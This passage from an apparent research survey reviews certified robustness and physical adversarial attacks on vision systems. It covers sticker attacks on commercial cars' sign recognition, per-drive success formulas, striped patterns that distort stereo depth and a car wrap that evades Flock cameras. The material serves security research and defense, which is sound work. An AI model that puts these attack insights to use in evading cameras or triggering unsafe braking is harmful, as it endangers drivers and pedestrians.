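In *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) reduce the number of rendered pictures by reusing ordinary pixel smoothing. They divide the range of camera motion into small steps, render one picture at each step, and compute an L2 certificate for each picture. The remaining problem is to cover the views between the steps.

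Suppose two neighboring pictures are a distance D apart. If the step is short enough, every pixel in a view between them takes its value from one picture or the other. The squared distances from that view to the two pictures add up to D², so the smaller distance is at most D/√2. If D/√2 is below the certified radius of both pictures and both have the same label, every view between them has that label too. With a radius of 0.64, the pictures can be up to 0.9 apart.

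The method reached about 80% certified accuracy with 30% of the rendered pictures. It is the clearest evidence for Mangal and colleagues' second claim, because small norm certificates, each too small to be much use alone, together cover a large physical change. One version of the method needs only a single picture with depth information instead of a full model of the scene.

*Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* replaces the random votes with limits on every pixel's value, so its certificates hold with certainty.

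### Signs and runways

A flat object needs no 3D model, because an exact formula links any two views of it. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, use the matrix

H = K(R − t nᵀ/d)K⁻¹.

K contains the camera's focal length and image center, R and t are the camera's rotation and movement, n is the direction the object's surface faces, and d is its distance from the camera. The matrix maps each pixel of the new view to its place in the original picture, so the certifier can calculate the pixel's value for any camera position.

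As the camera turns, one pixel may go from black to white and then to gray. The certifier calculates the pixel's value at several angles and encloses the results between straight lines. It then uses a limit on how fast the value can change to ensure that the value also stays between the lines at the angles it didn't calculate. If a pixel has the value 0.5 at both 0 and 1 degree and can change by at most 0.2 per degree, it must stay between 0.4 and 0.6 over that range. A network verifier, the same kind of program that handles norm balls, then checks whether any pixel values between the lines could change the label.

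Durand and colleagues applied this to networks from the verification competition VNN-COMP, with 100 pictures from each dataset:

| Camera turn of up to 5 degrees | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the line of sight (roll) | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Up or down (pitch) | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Left or right (yaw) | 25% | 7% | 0% |

For MNIST, the certified share under yaw fell from 76% at 1 degree to zero at 10. No traffic sign received a certificate for movements of up to one meter. The verifier may be part of the reason, since it timed out in 178 traffic-sign cases, but earlier tests had already shown the sign networks to be fragile under norm-bounded changes. None of the MNIST or sign networks had special training for camera motion, unlike the networks that reached 81.7% in the simulated rooms.

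Durand and colleagues also tested a network that tells a pilot whether the runway is visible. It kept its correct answer on only 16% of pictures for camera movements of 10 cm, and on 1% for turns of 1 degree. They chose this task, where an error is less critical, to follow 2024 guidance on machine learning from the US and European aviation regulators (the FAA and EASA). In their view, a system in a regulated field needs formal guarantees for the conditions it can be expected to meet, and norm certificates leave out most of these.

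### Rendered scenes

In *Abstract Rendering*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2025) certify networks on detailed 3D scenes, represented either by the colored blobs of Gaussian splatting or by a neural network that gives the color and opacity at each point. For a range of camera positions, their program computes upper and lower limits at every step of the rendering, ending with limits for each pixel. A standard verifier then passes these limits through the classifier, much as in interval bound propagation.

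The main difficulty is that blobs hide one another, and their order can change as the camera moves. Suppose a white blob with opacity 0.8 is always one unit in front of another with opacity 0.5. Their combined brightness is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. If the program keeps only a separate range of distances for each blob, the ranges may overlap. It then has to allow for either order and gets brightness limits of 0.6 and 1.2. Ji and colleagues compare the blobs in pairs, which preserves the fact that one is always in front and gives exactly 0.9.

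Researchers moved a virtual camera in a full circle around each of three objects and checked a CIFAR-10 classifier at every point. To keep the limits tight, they divided the circle into 62,832 intervals, each about 4 mm long for the airplane.

| Object | Intervals with correct labels in sampled views | Certified intervals | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 96.0% | 74.5% | 19 hours |
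| Car | 96.3% | 76.7% | 15 hours |
| Truck | 71.8% | 31.9% | 16 hours |

The percentages are shares of the circle around one object, so they can't be compared with certified accuracy on a set of test images. In a similar test, a small YOLO detector provably kept a confident box around the airplane in 51.4% of the intervals along a six-meter path. All these guarantees assume that the digital scene matches the real one.

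Two papers from 2026 apply the same idea to estimating where the camera is. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* computes a network's weights from the geometry of the camera and a known object instead of learning them, which makes it possible to bound the error in the estimated position. *Perception with Guarantees* covers all six numbers that describe the camera's position and orientation.

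### Objects with an arbitrary texture

Athalye and colleagues' printed turtle fooled a classifier from many angles. Camera certificates cover changes in viewing angle, but only for an object whose colors are known and fixed, so they don't apply when an attacker paints the object.

Ji and colleagues also let some features of the scene vary, such as the hue of all points together or the color of two trees. They calculated limits for the resulting pictures but didn't certify a classifier under these changes. Their program could in principle give every blob its own range of colors, which would include almost any texture. But their model of the airplane has 51,316 blobs with three color values each, so this would mean 153,948 parameters instead of one. The camera certificates were possible because the range could be divided into small intervals, which is infeasible with that many parameters.

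A limit on how much the texture can change would help. Suppose each texture color changes by at most 4/255 and, in a fixed pose, the weights that combine texture colors into each pixel add up to no more than 1. Then no pixel changes by more than 4/255, and an ordinary L∞ certificate covers the object in that pose. The turtle's pattern was clearly visible, so a limit this low would probably exclude it.

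If the attacker can use any colors, more computation would not solve the problem, because the attacker could paint the turtle to match the floor behind it, at least as seen from one position, and even a perfect classifier could not then recognize it. A certificate would have to assume a limit on how much of the surface the attacker can paint, such as one sticker of known size anywhere on the object, and hold for a range of camera positions. None of the camera and rendering methods described here combines a patch certificate with a camera certificate in this way.

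## From one image to a working vehicle or camera

The attacks and certificates described so far deal with one picture at a time. A car approaching a stop sign at 30 miles per hour films it for several seconds, and its software turns dozens of pictures into one decision. An attack that works in half of those pictures may have no effect on the car, or it may succeed on almost every drive.

### Tests on commercial cars

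At least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States offer cars that read traffic signs with a camera and show them to the driver. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test of published attacks on these systems. They borrowed or rented four recent cars, which they call C1 to C4. By agreement with the manufacturers, they reveal only that the four are among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

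All the attacks used stickers to hide signs from the cars. Wang and colleagues had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the stickers on two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and tested whether they also worked on the cars. They rebuilt three published attacks: the Eykholt team's stickers for detectors, an attack by Zhao and colleagues from 2019 and one by Jia and colleagues from 2022. C1 and C2 recognize stop signs, and C2, C3 and C4 recognize speed limits, which makes five functions to attack. Testing each function with three methods and two detectors gave 30 combinations.

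The team drove each combination three times at 5 miles per hour across the roof of a parking structure in bright sunshine, starting about 50 meters from the sign. A stop-sign attack succeeded if the dashboard did not show the sign before the car passed it, and a speed-limit-sign attack succeeded if the dashboard did not show the limit as the car went by.

The cars recognized the unaltered signs on every run. Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect on any run, and the other two hid a stop sign from C2 on all three runs.

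| Attack | Success on other research models, as first published | Combinations that fooled a car |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| Jia and colleagues | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Only one attack failed every time, and it had the best published record. Jia and colleagues had also reported fooling a commercial car, but they tested only one car and did not name it.

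Three runs are too few to establish a success rate. A sticker that hides the sign on only 37% of drives would work on all three runs about 5% of the time. Driving at 5 miles per hour also favored the cars, because their software had five times as long to find the sign as it would at 25 miles per hour. A car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 meters at the lower speed and 4.5 seconds at the higher one.

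Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This figure is probably too high, because they counted all sales of five brands but tested cars from only four, and they assumed that every model of a brand uses the same system.

### The 2019 test on a single car

Attackers had much better results in an earlier experiment. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at Harman International, an automotive supplier, altered speed-limit signs so that a car would read a different speed. They had no access to the car's software either.

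Morgulis and colleagues generated about 1,500 altered signs using their own classifiers, displayed them on a television screen and photographed the screen from various angles and distances. About 100 signs misled a separate classifier in more than 90% of the views. From these, they chose a smaller set with changes of varying visibility and printed it at full size. They judged visibility by eye because L1 and L2 norms had turned out to be poor measures of it.

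The researchers drove the car past the signs for several laps at 30 to 70 km/h on a test track in the Negev desert. They counted it as a success if the car read the wrong speed they had chosen or if its sign recognition froze for about a minute. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those that worked did so on almost every lap.

The 40% is not comparable with the two successes in 30, because Morgulis and colleagues selected their signs from a much larger number, whereas Wang and colleagues tested every combination they had planned. Also, if a car did not react to a sign, Morgulis and colleagues counted the attack as a failure, while Wang and colleagues counted it as a success. But an attacker can also select signs, so the 2019 test by Morgulis and colleagues fairly shows what a patient attacker could do to one car.

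### Cars that remember signs

Wang and colleagues investigated why so few of their attacks worked. They parked each car, held a sign in front of it for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove the car past the place where the sign had been. C2, C3 and C4 retained the sign detection in every trial, while C1 never did.

Software that tracks objects from frame to frame usually drops an object within three seconds of it disappearing from view. These three cars instead store a sign's type and position until they have driven past it. This suits the display's purpose, because a driver needs to know about a stop sign until the car reaches it, even if a truck temporarily blocks the camera's view.

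If a car keeps detected signs in memory, one successful appearing attack is enough to store a sign that does not exist, while a hiding attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect the real sign.

Memory cannot fully explain the results on the parking roof, because C1 resisted every attack without such a memory, while the only car the stickers fooled, C2, had one. Many of the stickers may have failed to mislead the cars' own detectors, which probably differ from the two public ones.

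### From success per picture to success per drive

Wang and colleagues express the effect of memory in two formulas. Let d be the distance at which the car can first detect the sign, v its speed, and t the time it needs to memorize a sign. The approach then contains m = d/(vt) detection moments. A car that can see a sign from 30 meters away, travels at 12 meters per second (27 miles per hour) and needs half a second has 30/(12 × 0.5) = 5 of them. If the attack succeeds at moment i with probability fᵢ, and the moments are independent, then

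success of a hiding attack = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_m,

success of an appearing attack = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − f_m).

If an attack has an independent 50% chance of working at each of five moments in a drive, a hiding attack that must work at all five succeeds on about 3% of drives (0.5⁵), while an appearing attack that needs to work only once succeeds on 97%. Both attacks would score 50% in a test that reported only the average over all pictures.

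The moments are not independent, because the sign, the printed pattern and the weather stay the same throughout the approach. This dependence makes a hiding attack succeed more often and an appearing attack less often. In the extreme case, the attack works either at all five moments or at none, and both kinds of attack succeed on 50% of drives. Suppose instead that the pattern works at 90% of moments on cloudy days and at 10% on sunny days, and that half of all days are cloudy. The average is still 50%, but the hiding attack succeeds on 30% of drives and the appearing attack on 70%.

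The chance of success also varies with distance. Wang and colleagues printed the three hiding attacks and measured them outdoors at up to 30 meters, this time testing each attack against the research detectors it was designed for. They then used their formula to estimate the chance of success per drive at 25 to 35 miles per hour.

| Attack | Average over all pictures | Weakest distance range | Estimated success per drive |
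|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 10.0% (5–10 m) | 6.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 87.1% | 56.6% (5–10 m) | 45.1% |
| Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 3.1% (15–20 m) | 5.2% |

The estimates in the last column are probably too low. Nobody outside the manufacturers knows how long a car needs to memorize a sign, so the team averaged over values of t between 0.05 seconds and one second. At the shortest value and 30 miles per hour, the formula treats the approach as 45 independent moments, although pictures taken a twentieth of a second apart are almost identical. The Eykholt team's stickers, however, work worst at 5 to 10 meters. If the car can memorize a sign from a single picture taken in that range, the attack cannot succeed on more than about 10% of drives, whether or not the moments are independent.

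The formula also counts a late detection as a failed attack, even if the car is already too close to stop comfortably. A car traveling at 30 miles per hour needs 22.5 meters to stop if it brakes firmly, at 4 m/s². The Eykholt team's stickers hid the sign in at least 99.9% of pictures taken from more than 20 meters away. A car that first detects the sign at 15 meters can still stop, but only by braking at 6 m/s². The attack could therefore cause sudden braking on many of the drives counted as failed attacks.

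By the same reasoning, appearing attacks do much better than hiding attacks over a whole drive. In tests on known detectors, the appearing attack by Zhao and colleagues worked in about a third as many pictures as their hiding attack, but its estimated success per drive was 87.6%, compared with 45.1% for the hiding attack. Against six detectors not used to design the attacks, the estimates were 64.2% for appearing and 12.4% for hiding. A refinement that raised one appearing attack's success per picture by 22 percentage points added less than two points per drive, because the simpler version already reached 98.2%. These figures are calculated from tests on research models, since Wang and colleagues did not try appearing attacks on the four cars.

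Attacks that change one sign into another, such as those of Morgulis and colleagues, also depend on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one in the vehicle's memory. If it does, the last pictures taken before the car passes the sign decide which speed limit the driver sees. Otherwise the first reading counts, and the attack has to work from far away.

### One certified picture against a hiding attack

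Memory helps a certified defense in the same way. Suppose a detector provably reports the stop sign in one picture, whatever the sticker shows. If the car then keeps that sign in memory, it does not matter how many other pictures the attacker controls. Wang and colleagues argue that defenses in general have to stop a hiding attack only once, but an appearing attack every time.

One certified picture is enough only if the sticker fits within the certified size in that picture, the guarantee covers every step from finding the sign to naming it, and the car stores the sign after a single detection and doesn't let a later wrong reading erase it. In the memory tests, one second of pictures was enough, and that was the shortest duration tested.

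The certified picture also has to come early enough for the car to stop. In the earlier example of two strips on a stop sign, a certificate for the whole scene was useful only between 3.0 and 4.6 meters from the sign. At 20 miles per hour, a camera taking 20 pictures per second gets three or four in that stretch. But the car needs 5.0 meters to stop from that speed, even with emergency braking at 8 m/s², so all of these pictures come too late.

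Certified accuracy on a test set is enough to calculate the chance of at least one certified picture only when the pictures are independent. With mask-aware training, PatchCleanser certified 60% of traffic-sign pictures. If five pictures of a sign were independent, at least one would have a certificate in 1 − 0.4⁵ = 99% of cases.

But pictures of the same sign tend to fail for the same reason. If a mask hides the digits of a speed-limit sign in one picture, it will probably hide them in the next one too. If each sign is certified in either all of its pictures or none, the chance of getting at least one certified picture stays at 60%. A proper test would film complete approaches and count how many contain a certified picture while the car can still stop.

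Errors add up over many images. DetectorGuard gave a false alarm on 4.0% of clean images. At 20 images per second, that would average 0.8 false alarms per second, though they would probably come in clusters. Randomized smoothing typically allows a one-in-a-thousand chance of error for each certificate, and a camera taking 20 images per second takes 1,000 in 50 seconds. Certificates that don't use sampling avoid this error.

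A certificate also does not help against attacks outside its threat model. In *Adversarial Background*, Onoda, Tsuruoka and colleagues filled the entire scene with an adversarial texture. In simulation, this lowered a detector's recall for people by 43 percentage points, and by 35 points when ObjectSeeker protected the detector. None of ObjectSeeker's masks can remove a texture that fills the scene, so its certificate does not cover this attack. On a 70-inch monitor, the attack prevented detection in 70% of video frames. At that rate, a system that needs to detect a person only once in five independent moments would miss them 17% of the time.

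### Certificates against appearing attacks

Certified accuracy on pictures of real signs is weak evidence of robustness to appearing attacks, which begin with a scene that has no sign. The relevant measure would be the share of sign-free scenes in which the detector provably reports no sign, whatever the patch shows. Because the system remembers signs it has detected, this guarantee would have to hold at every moment. If it held for 60% of scenes and five moments were independent, it would hold at all five in only 8% of cases. If it held for 99% of scenes, that would rise to 95%.

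Better training cannot extend a certificate against appearing attacks to patches of every size, because a patch could be an exact picture of a stop sign. A detector that provably reports nothing in that case would have to ignore a real stop sign of the same size in the same place, since the two images would be identical. The certificate can therefore cover only patches smaller than the smallest sign the car has to detect.

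The car needs information from outside the picture, such as a detailed map, to rule out larger false signs. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that the brands they tested combine the camera with other sources to read signs. A map could not have helped the four cars anyway, because the signs stood on the parking roof only for the experiment.

### From a patch to braking and steering

A detector error matters only if it changes what the car does. Closed-loop tests check this by letting the car react, so each decision affects the next camera image.

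DiPalma, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Demo*, put an adversarial patch on the back of a box truck, which offers a large flat surface directly in front of the following car. They optimized the patch over many frames to lower the detector's confidence that a truck was there, with the aim of making the following car drive into it. Their simulator videos showed the attack affecting the behavior of a representative self-driving system, not just its detector. They present this as a demonstration and do not give a success rate over many drives.

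Camouflage that covers a whole object can also cause errors in a car's estimate of where the object is. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes a texture that makes an object seem to merge with the background when a car measures distance with two cameras. The researchers tested it in simulations and on real recordings, in varying light and weather and from different viewpoints. When they ran the attack on a complete driving system, the system missed obstacles and planned unsafe paths.

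Such tests find failures but cannot prove that a car is safe. A proof would have to cover every position the car could reach, because a wrong decision changes where the camera takes the next picture. The proof could use the certified output for each picture that has a certificate, but for the rest it would have to allow for any output the attacker might cause.

Such a proof would be simpler if the car remembered the signs it detected. If it provably detects and stores a stop sign 25 meters away, the proof doesn't have to cover what a sticker does in later images. It only has to show that the car stops in time. Braking from 30 miles per hour at 4 m/s² takes 22.5 meters, which leaves 2.5 meters, or less than a fifth of a second, for the system to react and apply the brakes.

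### Striped patterns and stereo cameras

Many robots and some self-driving cars use stereo cameras, which estimate distance from two pictures taken side by side. A nearby object appears at noticeably different positions in the two pictures, and a distant one at almost the same position. The shift in pixels, called the disparity s, gives the distance

Z = fB/s,

where f is the focal length in pixels and B is the space between the cameras. With f = 700 pixels and B = 12 cm, an object 7 meters away has a disparity of 12 pixels.

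To find the disparity, the software looks for the same detail in both pictures. A repeating pattern has several equally good matches. If stripes on the object repeat every four pixels, a disparity of 8 or 16 fits about as well as 12, and the software may place the object at 10.5 or 5.25 meters.

In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) showed that an attacker can use this to control the estimated distance. They trace the weakness to how stereo cameras sample pixels and how the cameras are calibrated. Simple repeating patterns worked without being optimized against a neural network. The team tested the attack on two common matching algorithms, three neural networks, a system that combines stereo pictures with laser measurements, and two commercial cameras. On one of the cameras, the ZED2, it made obstacles seem up to 20 meters farther away or 12 meters closer.

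According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), the researchers also projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and the perception system placed part of the vehicle closer than it was. A half-second attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used self-driving framework. In the driving simulator CARLA, the attack worked at speeds of up to 40 km/h.

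An attacker who wants to cause braking needs only a short error, as in an appearing attack. An attack that makes a real obstacle seem farther away would probably have to last longer to cause a collision, since the car could still brake as soon as it measured the distance correctly.

Repeating patterns don't always mislead stereo matching. *DepthVanish* (2025) tested a patch that simply repeated a pattern, and the estimated distance was 7.1 meters when the true distance was 7 meters. The researchers concluded that repetition over the whole picture could mislead stereo matching, but repetition within a patch was not enough by itself. The 2026 results show that a pattern on part of the scene can succeed, so the outcome must depend on details such as the pattern's spacing and the matching method.

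The same errors can occur without an attacker, for example when a robot's camera faces a fence with evenly spaced bars. Bhupathiraju and colleagues found existing defenses ineffective and developed their own, which uses the similarity scores of competing matches to detect and suppress false distances.

The patch certificates for classifiers and detectors do not cover this attack, because they guarantee labels or boxes, not distances. A certificate for distance would have to bound how much a patch can change the estimated distance. It would also have to allow for two altered regions, since a pattern on one object appears in both images, at positions that depend on the object's true distance.

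### A wrapped car and a license plate camera

Flock Safety makes roadside cameras that read license plates and also identify cars by features such as make, color and damage. In August 2026, the security researcher Bill Swearingen covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with a computer-generated pattern and drove it past a Flock camera in a single public test at Def Con, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. He had run about 31 million tests before printing the pattern. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock’s Cameras Couldn’t Tell* reported that, by his account, the camera recorded the car but did not classify it as a car.

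Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* gives a more detailed and less favorable account of the wrap. It describes tests by Donut Media, a car channel that worked with Swearingen's project. Without a wrap, the camera was over 90% confident that the Yaris was a vehicle. According to Swearingen, the camera saves a picture only if its confidence is at least 75%. With the pattern on the body alone, the camera still detected the car, and at some moments the wrap seemed to make no difference. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view.

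If Swearingen is right about the threshold, the wrap has to keep the camera's confidence below 75% the whole time the car is in view, because one confident detection is enough for the camera to save a picture. A sticker that hides a stop sign faces the same difficulty. Carscoops does not report how many times the wrapped car passed the camera, so the test shows that the wrap can work but not how often.

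A pattern for one camera may also fail on the next. Swearingen told Fast Company Middle East that he had beaten every model he tested, but that a pattern made for one model often won't work on several others. The results on the four cars were similar, since the only stickers that worked fooled a single function of a single model.
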